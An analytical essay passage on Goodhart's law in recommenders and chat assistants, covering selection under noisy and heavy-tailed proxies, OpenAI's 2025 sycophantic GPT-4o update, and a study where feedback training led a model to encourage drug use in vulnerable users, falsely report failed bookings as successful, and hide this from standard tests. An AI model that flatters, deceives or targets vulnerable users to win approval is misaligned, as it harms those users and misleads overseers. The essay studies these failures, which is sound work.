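*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional form isn't what Goodhart's original law was about. That seems right, since in this form the relationship between proxy and value stays the same, and the selected items are only worse than their scores suggest.

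### Selection on noise

Let $M$ be an item's proxy score and $V$ its user value, both in standard deviations (SD) from the average. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$V = \rho M + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of $M$. This gives $V$ a variance of $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2) = 1$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with $M$, as required. Since $Z$ averages zero whatever the score is,

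$$E[V \mid M=m] = \rho\, m$$

One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 for its predictions of survey answers. If a proxy has this correlation with value, an item 3 SD above average on the proxy is expected to be only 0.6 SD above average on value. The actual value of such items varies around 0.6 with an SD of 0.98, so about 27% of them are worse than the average item.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as value plus normally distributed noise. If the correlation between the proxy and value is 0.2, the noise has 24 times the variance of value. If value has an SD of 1, the proxy has an SD of 5, so an item whose proxy score is 3 SD above average is 15 points above average. On average, 0.6 of those points are value and 14.4 are noise.

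Selecting on such a proxy still helps, and stricter selection helps more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because the platform can use Bayes' rule to predict a value of 0.6 instead of 3. But multiplying every score by 0.2 leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose new and familiar videos are equally good on average, but the correlation between score and value is 0.2 for new videos and 0.5 for familiar ones. The expected value is then 0.6 for a new video scoring 3 SD and 1.0 for a familiar one scoring 2 SD, so the familiar one should rank first.

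### Heavy-tailed errors

The gain can disappear if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In this invented example, half of all items are good, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. The proxy is the value plus an error, and the platform keeps only the highest-scoring items. The errors follow either a bell curve or a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean and SD. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ of at least 1.

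| Items kept | Share that are good, normal error | Share that are good, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 56% | 69% | 89% |
| Top 1.2% | 97% | 66% |
| Top 0.12% | 99% | 58% |
| Top one in a million | 99.8% | 51% |

With heavy-tailed errors, mild selection works very well but strict selection hardly works at all. To pass the strictest threshold, a score of 100, a good item needs an error above 99 and a bad item needs one above 100. Those errors are almost equally likely, so being good is hardly an advantage. With normal errors, a bad item needs an error about 500 times rarer than the one a good item needs. An app that shows someone 400 videos a day out of several billion is more selective than the threshold in the last row.

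Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the selected items falls back to the average for all items as the selection threshold rises. With light-tailed errors, the expected value keeps rising as long as value has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst items, strict selection picks out those items, and the result can be much worse than no selection.

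El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. They chose among 100,000 versions of the recommender using a test that underestimated this effect. The version with the best test score (61,099) had a true score of only 986, while another had a true score of 56,539, even though test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The researchers don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems.

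Popularity counts probably contain very large errors. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, their popularity varied widely between identical settings, and quality predicted popularity poorly. Errors in predicted probabilities are less of a risk because a probability can't exceed 1, so an error in one can add at most its weight to a score. Watch time in seconds has no such limit, which is a reason to cap it.

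### Flattery in ChatGPT

Companies commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. This works like OneRec's training, except that the reward model learns from people's judgements of answers. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty isn't a reliable safeguard if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because an assistant can raise its average score by giving a few answers that the reward model vastly overrates and otherwise changing very little. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but the guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors don't depend on the quality of the answer, and in practice they probably do.

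In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

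The new model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and trusted the users' reaction. This suggests that people like a flattering assistant at first, although the test covered the whole update and they may have liked something else about it. Neither the test nor the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measured how flattery affected people, such as whether they acted on an impulse the assistant had encouraged.

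In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube and Facebook had learned something similar about clickbait, but from experiments lasting months or years. OpenAI reversed its update within days, so the incident doesn't show whether flattery would eventually have driven users away.

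### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more harmful results of such training. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to many of these users, and training made the kinds of answers they approved more likely. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use in users who wanted support for it. When a booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened.

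In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most approval, because encouraging everyone would lose thumbs-up ratings from the other 98%. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training. An average over all users could also miss the harm, as in the earlier example of a ranking that hurts 2% of a platform's users.

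The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations but made the model look better on the tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

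The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers decided how vulnerable users would respond. It shows what training can exploit, but not how many people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether the models' answers were correct.

### Return visits as a goal

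OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. As with Kuaishou's retention policy, the company can't tell from visits alone whether people come back for useful answers or flattering ones.

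Retention thus seems to be at least a company goal at OpenAI, which is one of the four levels of objective described at the start. Engagement also matters in launch tests, since the company's account of the GPT-4o update includes usage patterns among its A/B test metrics. Neither document names retention as a reward in training, but weights and launch decisions can still favour it indirectly.

### Language models as judges of engagement

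Developers also use language models in place of human raters. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested whether the models' judgements match real engagement on the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit. For each question, they compared four answers with different levels of votes.

| Model used as judge | Average rank correlation with votes |
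|---|---|
| Claude | 0.182 |
| Llama | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek | −0.080 |
| ChatGPT | −0.127 |

All four models identified the answer with the most votes less often than the 25% expected by chance. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step explanations. Votes on the real answers were more closely associated with emotion and memorable phrasing.

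Votes are also a proxy, so this doesn't show that the models judged quality badly. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's popularity, but an answer posted early can still collect more votes than a better one posted late. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones, they chose the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse in 60% of comparisons, even without the researchers' method for improving the AI answers. The judges were also general-purpose models, so the reward models that companies train on human ratings might do better.

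### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies optimize both recommenders and assistants for predicted approval, and often rely on short tests to check the result. Both kinds of system can also adapt to the individual user. But an assistant trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about the rater, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that training on users' own feedback removes this protection.

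A recommender can only choose among existing items, such as a comforting video for a lonely person, while an assistant can write flattery for that person alone. Training an assistant can therefore reach an extreme score on the learned proxy in many more ways. Developers can correct an assistant faster, though. OpenAI could restore its old model in about a day. A platform can change its ranking weights just as fast, but the content changes only after publishers notice and adapt. Assistants also largely avoid gaming by outside creators, since there is no ranking for them to compete in, although users can still give dishonest feedback to steer the training.

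An assistant can also ask whether someone wants comfort or criticism before it answers. The question fits naturally into a conversation, while surveys interrupt a feed and most users ignore them. But asking doesn't settle which preference should count, since someone about to send an angry letter may well ask for encouragement.

Recommenders have far more data on outcomes than AI assistants do. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that by mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 messages per user per week. A typical user of the short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied gets about 2,800 videos a week, and the app can record how long each one held their attention. People mostly act on an assistant's advice outside the conversation, so if someone praises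 the advice but regrets following it a month later, the company may only have a record of the praise.
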